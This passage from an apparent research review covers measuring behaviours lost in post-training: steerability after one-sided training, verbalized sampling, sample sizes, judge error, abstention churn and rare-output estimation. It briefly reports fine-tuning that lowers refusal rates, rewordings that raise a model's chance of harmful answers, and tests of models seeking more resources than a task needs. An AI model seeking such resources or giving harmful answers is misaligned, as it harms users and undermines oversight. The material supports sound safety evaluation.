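The easiest test is to ask the model outright to abstain when a question is unanswerable. The developer can also test recognition, by showing the model an abstention and a guess, then asking which one admits that the question is unanswerable. A third test is to sample many responses to the same prompt, in case abstentions have become rare but still occur. Repeated sampling can reveal abilities that a single attempt often misses. On GSM8K maths problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 base model's success rate rose from 56%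 on the first attempt to at least 94% within 16 attempts.

The last option is to retrain the model briefly and see how fast it starts abstaining again. Fast recovery suggests that some of what produced the behaviour survived, but only if a comparable model that never abstained takes longer to learn to abstain. Otherwise the retraining may have taught the behaviour from scratch.

### Training a model towards one side of a disagreement

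In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) used the first, second and fourth of these tests on models they had deliberately made one-sided. Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism, or deference to authority versus equal standing. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

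For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end, for a total of 12 runs per model. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They held out all questions about work and family, plus a third of the rest, for testing.

They measured the model's default by asking each question without naming a view. To test steerability, they described one view and told the model to answer accordingly "without exception". A question counted as steerable only if the model followed this instruction for both views. To test recognition, they asked which of the two answers matched a described view, and the model again had to be right for both views.

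With SFT, all three models chose the trained side on nearly every test question within a small fraction of the first pass through the training data. Steerability fell more slowly, but only slightly so for Llama, where it dropped from 88% to 27% within 48 updates, about a tenth of the first pass. The table shows Llama's results before training, after three passes, and after the recognition training described below. The last row is an automated judge's rating of written answers, where 7 means the answer fully expresses the requested view and 4 is neutral.

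| Llama 3.1, test questions | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows instructions to take either side | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Written answers follow the requested side | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

The losses were just as large on the work and family questions, so the models had learned to favour a value in general, not just the answers to particular questions.

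DPO can change a model's default without removing its steerability. GPT-4.1 mini's default collapsed almost completely at every setting, but steerability stayed above 80% at β = 2 and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. (The paper uses β for the inverse of this weight.) A developer who tested only the default would have seen little difference between a model that could still take the other side and one that mostly could not.

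In the RLHF runs, the trained side's share of default choices rose from 52% to 92% as β fell from 0.2 to 0.001. Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on labels from simulated annotators who disagreed. At β = 0.001, a 75–25 split produced the same near-total collapse as unanimous labels, with 93% of default choices going to the majority's side, and a 55–45 split still gave that side 70%. Each question had only one label, and the reward models trained on the 75–25 data generalised the majority view to more than 90% of the training questions, including most of those labelled the other way.

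The RLHF figures are less reliable than those for SFT. The researchers scored each model by the probabilities it gave the letters A and B, but many RLHF models gave most of their probability to other tokens. In free writing, the RLHF models' steerability also depended more on the length of training than on β. The weakly trained models were somewhat less steerable than the strongly trained ones.

### Does the model no longer know the other view?

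Dierking and colleagues distinguish two reasons why steering might fail. The model may be unable to tell which answer fits the requested view (a "can't" failure), or it may know which answer fits but not give it (a "won't" failure). Most were "can't" failures. At the end of Llama's SFT runs, only about one question in ten was a "won't" failure, where the model recognised both sides but did not follow the instructions.

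However, the recognition test may exaggerate the loss of knowledge, because it offers two answers to choose from, just as the training did. A model that has learned to pick the individualist answer from such pairs would fail the test even if it retained the concept of collectivism. Random guessing would get both sides right about 25% of the time. Llama got both right only 11% of the time, which suggests that it systematically picked the trained answer.

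The written answers also suggest that the knowledge survived. After 1,314 updates, Llama followed the instructions for both sides on only 0.7% of the two-option questions. When the researchers removed the options and told it to argue for the untrained side, its answers averaged 4.89 on the seven-point scale, still on the requested side of neutral. GPT-4.1 mini's written answers stayed highly steerable until the last two checkpoints. The ability to express the opposing view had weakened, but the two-option test made it look almost gone.

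The researchers tested whether recognition and steerability would recover together by training the collapsed Llama models only to match answers to described views, never to adopt a view. Steerability still rose above 90% after relatively few updates, and the models' default answers mostly stayed on the side they were originally trained towards. The exceptions were a model trained towards short-term thinking, which then chose that side only 35% of the time, and one trained towards competition and achievement, which did so 74% of the time.

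Dierking and colleagues acknowledge a simpler possible explanation for this recovery. The recognition and steering prompts use similar wording, so training on one may directly improve performance on the other. Recognition training might also have stopped the model from always picking the trained answer, without restoring any lost knowledge.

A smaller experiment on American political surveys shows why the retraining test needs a comparison model. Its two sides were the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans.

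| Political survey questions | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows instructions to take either side | 46% | 31% | 66% |
| Recognises both sides | 13% | 33% | 64% |

Recognition training made these models more steerable than the original model, so it must have taught them something new as well as undoing any damage. Recognition also rose during the one-sided training while steerability fell, so the two do not always rise together.

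The experiments show that strong one-sided training can damage steerability, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial models. Developers normally mix many objectives and kinds of data, whereas these models were trained on only a few hundred questions about a single value. GPT-4 wrote the CDEval questions, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. Each setting had only one training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

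### Fixing how often each view appears

Weaker training would preserve more views, but it would also weaken the improvements that developers want. Dierking and colleagues therefore propose letting the developer set a target q, which specifies how often each view should appear in the responses to a prompt. If p is how often each view actually appears, training maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model) − λ × KL(p ‖ q)

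where λ determines how strongly the target counts. At the optimum, the share of each view s is proportional to

p_RLHF(s)^(β/(β + λ)) × q(s)^(λ/(β + λ))

where p_RLHF is the share that the view would get from ordinary RLHF. The result is a compromise between the RLHF shares and the target. Within each view, the relative probabilities of different responses stay as RLHF would have set them, so the model can still learn to express a minority view well.

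In the earlier 60–40 example, ordinary RLHF leaves B with 1.7% at β = 0.1. The new objective, with a target of 40% for B, raises this to 9.7% at λ = 0.1 and 32% at λ = 1. As β shrinks towards zero, ordinary RLHF eliminates B. The new objective still leaves it with about 31% at λ = 1, but only 1.1% at λ = 0.1, so a weak target offers little protection.

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses a language model to decide which prompts involve the chosen value and to rate each response on a seven-point scale. It compares the target with the ratings pooled across all relevant prompts, because estimating the mix for each prompt separately would take too many samples. This makes the target easier to meet than the formula implies, because a model could always take the same side on a given question if it took the other side on enough other questions.

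In two trial runs, the researchers rewarded one side of one value and set a target distribution of answers for another. The rewarded side's average probability rose from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. The KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. Much of the second run's fall in divergence came from a drop in neutral answers, to which the target gave no weight. The researchers haven't tested whether the method preserves steerability. The method also requires a developer to name the views and choose their shares before training.

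### Do annotators prefer familiar text?

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace much of the loss of variety to the people who rate responses. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters share this typicality bias, they will give higher ratings to the more conventional of two equally good answers.

To test whether annotators prefer typical responses, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The researchers measured how typical each response was by the probability a base model gave it. Annotators rated the more typical responses as more helpful, with an estimated weight on typicality of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

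The correlation is clear, but it may not be entirely a bias. Helpfulness depends on more than correctness, and a response that a base model finds likely may also be clearer or more relevant. Either way, the effect on training would be similar. If the reward is the response's true quality plus t × log π₀(y), where π₀ is the starting model, the RLHF optimum becomes proportional to

π₀(y)^(1 + t/β) × exp(true quality/β)

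Training therefore changes the ratio between equally good answers by raising their starting odds to a power greater than 1. If the starting model prefers one answer to another by 80 to 20, the odds become about 94 to 6 when t = β, and more than 4,000 to 1 when t = 5β. The weights Zhang and colleagues estimated can't be used directly in this formula, because they are based on the average likelihood per token, whereas the formula uses the likelihood of the whole response.

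### Asking for several answers at once

Their remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. Instead of "Tell me a joke about coffee", the user asks for five jokes with their probabilities. A model that nearly always gives its most likely response will answer the first prompt with the same joke nearly every time. It will answer the second with a list of five jokes, which will usually differ from one another. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way and averaged the stated probabilities over ten trials, the averages closely matched how often each state appeared in a large collection of training text. When asked for one state at a time, the model kept naming the same few, such as California and Texas.

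The table shows how much 30 responses to the same prompt vary, averaged over several models. The scale is based on embedding distance and runs from 0 to 100.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | List of five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and human raters also judged them more varied. On questions with many valid answers, such as naming a US state, 100 responses covered 67% of the valid answers, up from 10%. The share of correct responses fell from 100% to 96%.

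Zhang and colleagues' basic prompt lowered an automated judge's quality score by 4.3 points for smaller models and 2.7 for larger ones, although they write that the method increases variety without harming quality. Typical scores on poems were in the low to mid 60s. Versions that had the model reason first or produce its list over several turns avoided most of the loss and improved the larger models' scores.

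Asking for probabilities may add little, since a plain list achieved 59% to 89% of the gains in the table. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as asking for all the answers in a list, or slightly worse. With up to 1,000 answers to simple questions, verbalized sampling covered 97.8% of the valid answers and the list covered 96.5% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With GPT-4o, verbalized sampling covered 92.2% and the list 94.1%.

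### Why switching off reasoning did not restore variety

Zhang and colleagues also tested their verbalized sampling prompt on Tülu 3 70B at successive stages of training. The base model's poems scored 45.4 for variety. When asked for one poem at a time, the model scored 20.8 after SFT and 10.8 after DPO, which is 24% of the base model's score. With verbalized sampling, it stayed near 30, about 67% of the base model's score. Changing the prompt therefore recovered more than half of the apparent loss.

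This seems to conflict with the Olmo 3 study, in which switching off a model's visible reasoning restored little or no variety on most tasks. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes in how people use a finished model can't fix the problem on their own. But their experiment changed only whether the model reasoned before answering, and each run still asked for a single answer. If training has made "time is a river" the most likely metaphor, it can remain so with or without reasoning, whereas a request for five different metaphors makes the model give four others.

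Both results make sense if training changed which answer the model gives first but left it able to list alternatives. Karouzos and colleagues are right that the narrowing is in the weights, because removing the reasoning did not undo it. The weights can also contain the knowledge needed to give more varied answers to a different request.

The 67% figure probably overstates how much of the original variety came back, because it compares lists from the trained model with single poems from the base model. Items in one list tend to differ because the model generates each one with the earlier ones in its context. A higher score also doesn't show that the same rare ideas returned. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) provides evidence that prompting doesn't recover all of the variety. Restoring some of the base model's layers in the trained model increased variety even when the prompt already used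 verbalized sampling.

### Describing a behaviour without being able to produce it

In the one-sided models, recognition and steerability mostly fell together. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) describe the opposite case in *Sample What You Say*, where recognition is intact but the behaviour is missing. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to draw randomly from a stated distribution. For five common types of distribution, the model correctly identified the type and its parameters 90% to 100% of the time. But when they described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%.

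Researchers use language models to simulate survey respondents, so it matters how often a model produces minority views. A model may have learned that a small share of a country's people hold an opinion and still produce that opinion far too often or too rarely.

Prompting helped only slightly. The researchers measured how far the model's draws were from the stated distribution, on a scale where 0 is as good as a perfect sampler. On types of distribution not included in training, the error was 0.589 with an ordinary prompt and 0.518 with verbalized sampling. About an hour of training on one graphics processor reduced the error to 0.376. In a separate experiment with opinion surveys and draws from an urn, training removed 80% to 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds.

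Arabi and colleagues did not test the corresponding base model, so their results don't show that post-training removed this ability. They cite earlier evidence that post-training makes such sampling worse, but the model may never have been good at it.

### What each test can show

| Test | If the behaviour appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for it | The model can still produce it on request | That instruction failed, but another might work |
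| Ask the model to recognise it | The model can distinguish it from the alternatives, but may be unable to produce it | The model may have lost the distinction, or the format may trigger a trained habit |
| Sample many times | It still occurs without a special request | It is probably rare on those prompts |
| Retrain briefly | The model can acquire it at that cost, and learning faster than a comparison model suggests that something survived | The examples, method or amount of training may have been unsuitable |

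A single success can show that a model can still produce a behaviour, but a failure rules out only the methods tried. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and other models for open-ended writing, using several existing methods for increasing variety. When they asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, Claude wrote only third-person stories with every one of these methods. A tester might have concluded that Claude could no longer write such a story in the second person.

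One way to get unusual responses from a model is to have it name the main decisions in a response, such as a story's setting or narrator, and list options for each. An external random number generator picks one option, and the model takes that choice into account when it lists the options for the next decision. When Claude picked from its own lists instead, it favoured options near the middle, and the variety of its responses to chat requests fell by about half. The model could still come up with unusual options, but it rarely chose them.

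A failed attempt to retrain a behaviour may also reveal little about whether it is gone. For example, reinforcement learning could not bring back the suppressed film quotation described earlier, but supervised fine-tuning might have, because with that method the developer supplies the text.

The same caution applies when a developer wants a behaviour to disappear. If a model gives no dangerous instructions in a test, it may still give them in response to a prompt that nobody tried.

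## How large a test shows that a rare behaviour has become rarer?

To show that a behaviour's rate has fallen from 3% to 1%, a developer needs about 770 independent responses from each version of the model. If both rates are ten times lower, the test has to be about ten times larger. It may need to be larger still, because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar. Comparing versions question by question is also difficult because a model's answers can change a lot between runs. In some small models, rerunning the same test turned 10% to 27% of the abstentions into stereotyped answers.

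### What an empty sample can show

If a model shows a behaviour in 1% of its responses, the chance that 100 independent responses contain no example is 0.99^100, or 37%. To get a bound from an empty sample, one can ask which rate p would leave n responses empty only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a behaviour doesn't appear in 300 responses, a developer can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 1%. After 3,000 responses without it, the bound is 0.1%.

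The developer has to measure both versions, because a bound on the new version's rate does not show that the rate fell. If the old version's rate was 0.5%, then 300 responses from the new version would contain no example 22% of the time even if the rate had not changed.

### How many responses a comparison needs

Let p₁ be the old rate and p₂ the new one. The usual approximation for the number of independent responses per version is

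n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real change of this size four times out of five.

| Old rate | New rate | Responses per version |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | about 60 |
| 3% | 1% | about 770 |
| 3% | 2% | about 3,800 |
| 1% | 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| 0.3% | 0.1% | about 7,800 |

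To show that a rare behaviour has fallen to a third of its earlier rate, a test needs enough responses to include about 23 examples from the old version of the model and 8 from the new one. The rarer the behaviour, the more responses this requires.

Many safety tests are much smaller than this. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and calculated the smallest change that each test could detect with 80% power. With 35 harmful requests, the refusal rate had to change by 11 to 23 percentage points to be detected at that power. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions. Kaplan therefore recommends that anyone who reports "no change" also report how large a change the test could have missed.

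An imperfect judge makes rare behaviours harder still to measure. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes an automated judge by its true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR), the share of other responses it flags by mistake. The rate that the judge reports is then

TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge catches 90% of abstentions and wrongly flags 1% of other responses. A fall in the true rate from 3% to 1% then appears as a fall from 3.7% to 1.9%, and detecting it takes about 1,340 responses per version instead of 770. If the behaviour disappears completely, the measured rate is still 1%. Judge errors matter less for common behaviours. In Kaplan's tests, they accounted for only 2% to 16% of the noise, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' responses.

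### Why ten responses to one prompt are not ten independent responses

A developer might collect 770 responses by running 77 prompts ten times each. If the model has the same 3% chance of abstaining on every prompt, this works as well as running 770 different prompts. But if it always abstains on 3% of prompts and never on the others, the repeats add nothing, so the test has only 77 independent observations and a 10% chance of including no prompt on which the model abstains.

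Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula. With n prompts and K responses to each, the variance of the measured rate is

(variance between prompts + average variance within a prompt / K) / n

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the error from variation within prompts, while adding prompts also reduces the error from differences between them. If differences between prompts account for a fifth of the total variance, 770 responses, ten to each of 77 prompts, give an estimate about as precise as 275 independent responses would.

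Related prompts cause the same problem. Miller found that treating related questions as independent can make the standard error too small. The correct standard error was three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and nearly twice as large on MGSM, which translates each maths problem into several languages.

Wording is another source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the variation due to questions, wordings and repeated runs. Averaging over more questions, wordings or runs reduces the corresponding variation. Extra responses don't remove the effect of choices such as the temperature or the scoring method, so testers have to repeat the test under other settings.

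Kaplan's results show that the measured change can depend heavily on whether the model reasons step by step. When three quarters of the medical advice in the training data was harmful, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B chose the unselfish answer 1.2 points less often than a model trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, it chose that answer 30.4 points less often.

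Miller also warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study. A low temperature can hide a rare behaviour completely, as it can when teacher responses are sampled for distillation.

### What pairing the prompts gains

Giving both versions the same prompts usually makes the comparison more precise. The variance of the difference between two measured rates is

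variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance is positive if both versions tend to show the behaviour on the same prompts. Suppose the old version always abstains on 3% of prompts and the new one always abstains on only a third of those. Pairing the results by prompt then cuts the number of prompts needed from about 770 to about 390. If both versions abstain at random, pairing doesn't reduce the number. In an example where two models' scores correlate at 0.5, Miller puts the reduction in variance at a third, but the paper's own formula gives a half.

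Comparisons between models still need to be paired by prompt when each prompt is sampled several times. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) collects eight responses to each of 200 prompts from each of four models. Estimating the uncertainty requires drawing whole prompts at random, each with its responses from all four models. Drawing each model's responses separately would discard the covariance between models.

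### Testing 200 behaviours at once

If a developer checks 200 behaviours and none has changed, a 5% false-alarm rate still produces about ten false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is more than 99.9%.

The strictest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% per behaviour for 200 tests. Detecting a fall from 3% to 1% then takes about 2,000 responses per version instead of 770. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed) with 0.05/200, the next with 0.05/199 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

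The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged behaviours, here to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank/200, and flags that behaviour and all those ranked before it. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing test results, offers both methods and applies them to every comparison, not only those the user wants to report.

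A developer can also use the 200 tests as a screen and repeat the flagged ones with new prompts. This would reduce the expected number of false alarms from about ten to about 0.5. Kaplan did something similar after a preliminary run on seven types of behaviour. The overall score had not changed, but two types had changed clearly, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two. On self-interest, which covers whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, the drop shrank from about 18 points to 12. Some shrinkage is normal, because choosing the largest changes tends to select ones that chance has exaggerated.

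### Comparing a model with itself

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (Rath, 2026) examined how much apparent loss comes from running the same model twice. The study used BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social stereotypes in which every question has an "unknown" option. An ambiguous question might mention an older and a younger person and ask which is forgetful without giving any evidence, so the right answer is "unknown". Other questions include the missing evidence, and the model should name the person it points to. There are 12,148 questions of each type, and each model answered the ambiguous ones five times at temperature 0.3.

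Rath took the ambiguous questions on which the original model had abstained and measured the share to which a trained model gave the stereotyped answer. Rath calls this share silence-loss. The churn floor is the same share with a second run of the original model in place of the trained model.

The floor can be high even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose that on one question a model picks "unknown" 20% of the time, the stereotyped answer 40% and the other person 40%. Whenever it picks "unknown" in one run, it has a 40% chance of giving the stereotyped answer in the next. Someone who compared the two runs question by question would conclude that 40% of these abstentions had turned into stereotyped answers.

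The floor was below 1% for two models that abstained reliably. It was 10.1% on one computer system and 14.5% on another for SmolLM2-1.7B, which usually abstained on a question in only one run out of five, and 27% for OLMo-2-1B. A silence-loss of 15% would therefore be serious damage in a model that abstains reliably, but indistinguishable from a rerun in OLMo-2-1B. Testers should measure the floor before they interpret any comparison of individual questions.

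Reruns don't capture all the noise. Rath also trained pairs of SmolLM2 models on the same data with different random seeds. Silence-loss between the two models in a pair ranged from 1.7% to 22.9%. Kaplan's repeated training runs agreed within their margins of error, but scores for the same unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

### Which scores notice which changes

Rath tested what common scores can detect by altering SmolLM2's recorded answers in known ways and recalculating the scores. One alteration changed abstentions into stereotyped answers. Another moved abstentions to different questions without changing the totals. The table shows how often each score detected a change to 5% of the relevant answers.

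| Score | Abstentions became stereotypes | Abstentions moved to other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overall stereotype score | 44% | 13% |
| Overall abstention rate | 87% | 10% |
| Silence-loss, compared with the floor | 98% | 95% |
| Correlation of abstention rates by question | 8% | 99% |

Overall scores almost never detected abstentions that had moved. Silence-loss detected both changes but does not distinguish between them, so a tester needs several scores to identify what happened.

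In a third alteration, Rath took questions that gave enough evidence to answer and changed the answers to "unknown". A common score for these questions counts how often the model picks the stereotyped person when the evidence points to the other one. This score showed a false improvement in 99% of the trials, because "unknown" never counts as picking the stereotyped person. When Rath counted only the answers that named someone, false improvements fell to 12%.

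The same illusion occurred in a real model. When Rath distilled SmolLM2-1.7B from Gemma-2-9B, SmolLM2's rate of stereotyped answers on these questions fell from 43.9% to 23.8%. But the share of questions on which it named anyone, which Rath calls commitment, also fell, from 98.8% to 59.6%. Among the answers that named someone, the stereotyped share fell only slightly, from 44.5% to 39.9%, while overall accuracy dropped from 54.9% to 35.9%. Testers should therefore report commitment alongside accuracy.

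Silence-loss can mislead in the same way. This model's silence-loss was 1.2%, well below the floor of 10.1%, mainly because it now abstained on 59% of the ambiguous questions. A model that abstained on every question would have a silence-loss of zero. To correct for this, Rath divides silence-loss by the model's overall rate of stereotyped answers and compares the result with the same ratio for reruns of the original.

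### What distillation adds to ordinary fine-tuning

Even when a difference exceeds the floor, distillation may not be the cause, because any fine-tuning might have reduced abstention. Rath therefore trained a control for each distilled model on the same 51,760 prompts, using the answers supplied with the prompts instead of the teacher's. The last two columns show silence-loss minus the floor, in percentage points, with a range where Rath trained three models.

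| Original model | Abstention on ambiguous questions | Churn floor | Control | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 0.3% | 3.0 to 6.4 | 5.8 to 8.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 83% | 0.4% | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 5% | 14.5% | −6.6 to −2.9 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 19% | 27% | 10.0 to 11.0 | 9.7 to 15.7 |

Gemma lost more abstentions with distillation than with the control training in every matched pair of runs, by 1.6 to 2.8 points. More than half of the loss would therefore have occurred without a teacher. The extra loss is small, and it is only moderately certain because the corrected ratios for the two kinds of training overlapped. Phi also lost more abstentions with distillation, but that result comes from one run of each kind. OLMo's abstentions were too unstable to support a conclusion.

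The overall abstention rate would have hidden some of these losses. One of the Gemma controls abstained on 82.4% of the ambiguous questions, more than the original's 76.6%, yet it gave stereotyped answers to 3.4% of the questions on which the original had abstained.

Kaplan's study also shows why a control matters. Qwen3.5-9B refused 87.1% of harmful requests before training, 78.6% after training on correct medical advice and 62.3% after training on harmful advice. Training on harmful advice appears to lower the refusal rate by 25 percentage points when the result is compared with the original model, but by only 16 when it is compared with the control, which was trained on correct advice. The control's own drop could have been due to chance.

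Lost abstentions on BBQ may not predict what a model writes when it has no options to choose from. When Rath removed the options, questions on which a distilled SmolLM2 had stopped abstaining were no more likely than others to draw a stereotyped answer, and they accounted for only 2% to 3% of all stereotyped answers. The study also covers only models of up to 3.8 billion parameters and one English-language test.

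### Repaired models that abstained whenever they could

Rath then tried to restore abstention in SmolLM2-1.7B by adding examples of it to the fine-tuning data. When these examples made up 1% to 7% of the data, the models chose "unknown" on at least 98% of the ambiguous questions, but also on nearly all the questions that had enough evidence to answer.

Rath tested what these models had learned with ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that all have a right answer. Rath ran the test once with its usual four options and once with "Cannot be determined" as a fifth. All figures are percentages.

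| Model | Accuracy, four options | Accuracy, five options | Chose "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 73 | 14 |
| Control | 76 | 76 | 3 |
| 1% abstention examples | 77 | 34 | 63 |
| 7% abstention examples | 75 | 4 | 95 |

The repaired models retained their science knowledge but had learned to abstain when a question offered that option, which Rath calls option capture. Pairing each ambiguous example with an answerable version of the same question did not prevent this. When such pairs made up 0.5% of the data, the model kept more of its original abstentions, but it still abstained on 39% of harder science questions, compared with 7% for the original model. DPO raised that figure to 87%.

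Two other repairs, mixing the original model's own answers into the data and adding a KL penalty, avoided option capture. With either repair, the model still lost abstentions, in most runs by more than the floor. A test of restored abstention therefore needs questions where abstaining is wrong.

Rath's results also depend on the parser, the program that extracts an answer letter from each response. A common fallback rule takes the first A, B or C anywhere in the response, so it would read "Answer: unknown" as A. This rule would have produced up to 91% of the recorded answers in the worst-affected models. Rath replaced it with stricter rules and excluded nine models that then had no readable answers. If the parser can read more responses from one version of a model than from another, the safest comparison uses only the responses it can read from both. Checking a sample from each version by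 hand would show whether the parser treats them alike, since training can change the format of answers as well as their content.

### Estimating very rare outputs

Ordinary sampling takes a lot of compute when a behaviour occurs only once in 100,000 responses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a sample containing no examples of the behaviour can't distinguish one tiny rate from another.

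Importance sampling avoids this by making the behaviour common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, add a vector to a model's internal activity that makes harmful responses more likely. They sample from this steered model and calculate

estimated rate = average of h × p(response) / q(response)

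where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, and p and q are the response's probabilities under the original and steered models. Suppose 200 of 1,000 steered responses are harmful and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 200/(1,000 × 2,000), or 1 in 10,000.

On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 steered responses generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling. They could check it only down to rates of about 1 in 10,000, and some of its estimates are far lower. The method also requires access to the model's weights, a reliable judge and a steered model that produces the same kinds of harmful response as the original.

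An accurate estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful response from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A developer who tracks only one wording could conclude that a behaviour has disappeared when it now occurs in response to another wording.

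Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the unmodified model instead. Their software pauses many responses partway through and groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare behaviour. It copies the likelier ones, drops some of the others and adjusts their weights so that the estimate stays right on average. At a rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and some versions were less efficient. With 14,336 samples per run, the best version's estimates typically varied between runs by more than the rate itself.

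Liu and colleagues also tested Angell and colleagues' method with 1,024 samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to requests about illegal goods at a rate of 0.25%. Angell and colleagues' method estimated this rate at 0.57% on average, compared with 0.31% for Liu and colleagues' own method.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared four methods for estimating the rates of rare outputs, using very small models whose true rates were known from about 4 billion samples. For the rarest outputs, two methods often returned exactly zero and a third was usually too high. The fourth, their own, was closer on average, but its estimates varied more. They conclude that the best choice depends on which error does more harm. In a search for lost behaviours, a false zero would make a surviving behaviour look lost, while an overestimate could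 hide a real loss.

Jones and colleagues forecast a behaviour's rate on the worst prompt in a large deployment by extrapolating from the ten highest rates in a small test. Of their forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34% were too low. The method can help a developer prepare for rare dangers, but it is far too imprecise to detect a threefold fall in a behaviour's rate.

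A developer doesn't need to count rare sightings if a single token determines the behaviour, as when a model picks "unknown" in a multiple-choice test without reasoning first. In such cases, Miller recommends reading that token's probability directly. The developer can then see a fall from 0.3% to 0.1% on a given question without any sampling, but still needs enough questions to know whether the fall is typical.

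The developer can also choose prompts that call for the behaviour. If the old version abstains on 90% of a set of unanswerable questions, about 30 questions are enough to detect a fall to 60%. The result applies only to questions of that kind.

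## Which methods find losses that nobody thought to test for?

Prompts chosen to elicit a behaviour can reveal its loss only if somebody has thought of that behaviour. Model diffing methods instead search for any differences between two versions of a model. They have found undocumented changes of style, a smaller range of character names and traces of training that researchers had deliberately hidden. But most tests of these methods used behaviours that training had added. There seems to be no study of whether any of them can find an unknown, rare behaviour that training removed by accident.

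### Comparing the answers

The simplest approach is to have a language model compare both versions' answers. Kempf and colleagues gave both versions the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash list the differences within each pair of responses. Their software grouped similar differences, and Gemini summarised each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". They kept a group only if at least 65% of its differences were in the same direction.

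They then tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge model read both responses, without knowing which version the hypothesis favoured, and picked the one that fitted it better, or neither. A hypothesis's frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge picked a response, and its accuracy is the share of those picks that were the predicted version. An older way of scoring merges the two:

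score = frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

A hypothesis that applies to 10% of prompts and is always right scores 0.1, the same as one that applies to every prompt and is right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Anyone looking for rare behaviours therefore needs to see how often a hypothesis applies separately from how often it is right.

The method worked well on a Qwen2.5-7B model that researchers had fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gave unethical or dangerous advice was 100% accurate and applied to 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%). The method also detected that the model's average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68. Hypotheses about the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite were less reliable, with an average accuracy of 63%. One real difference was that the newer version used typeset equations in 11.1% of its responses, compared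 with 5.2% for the older one.

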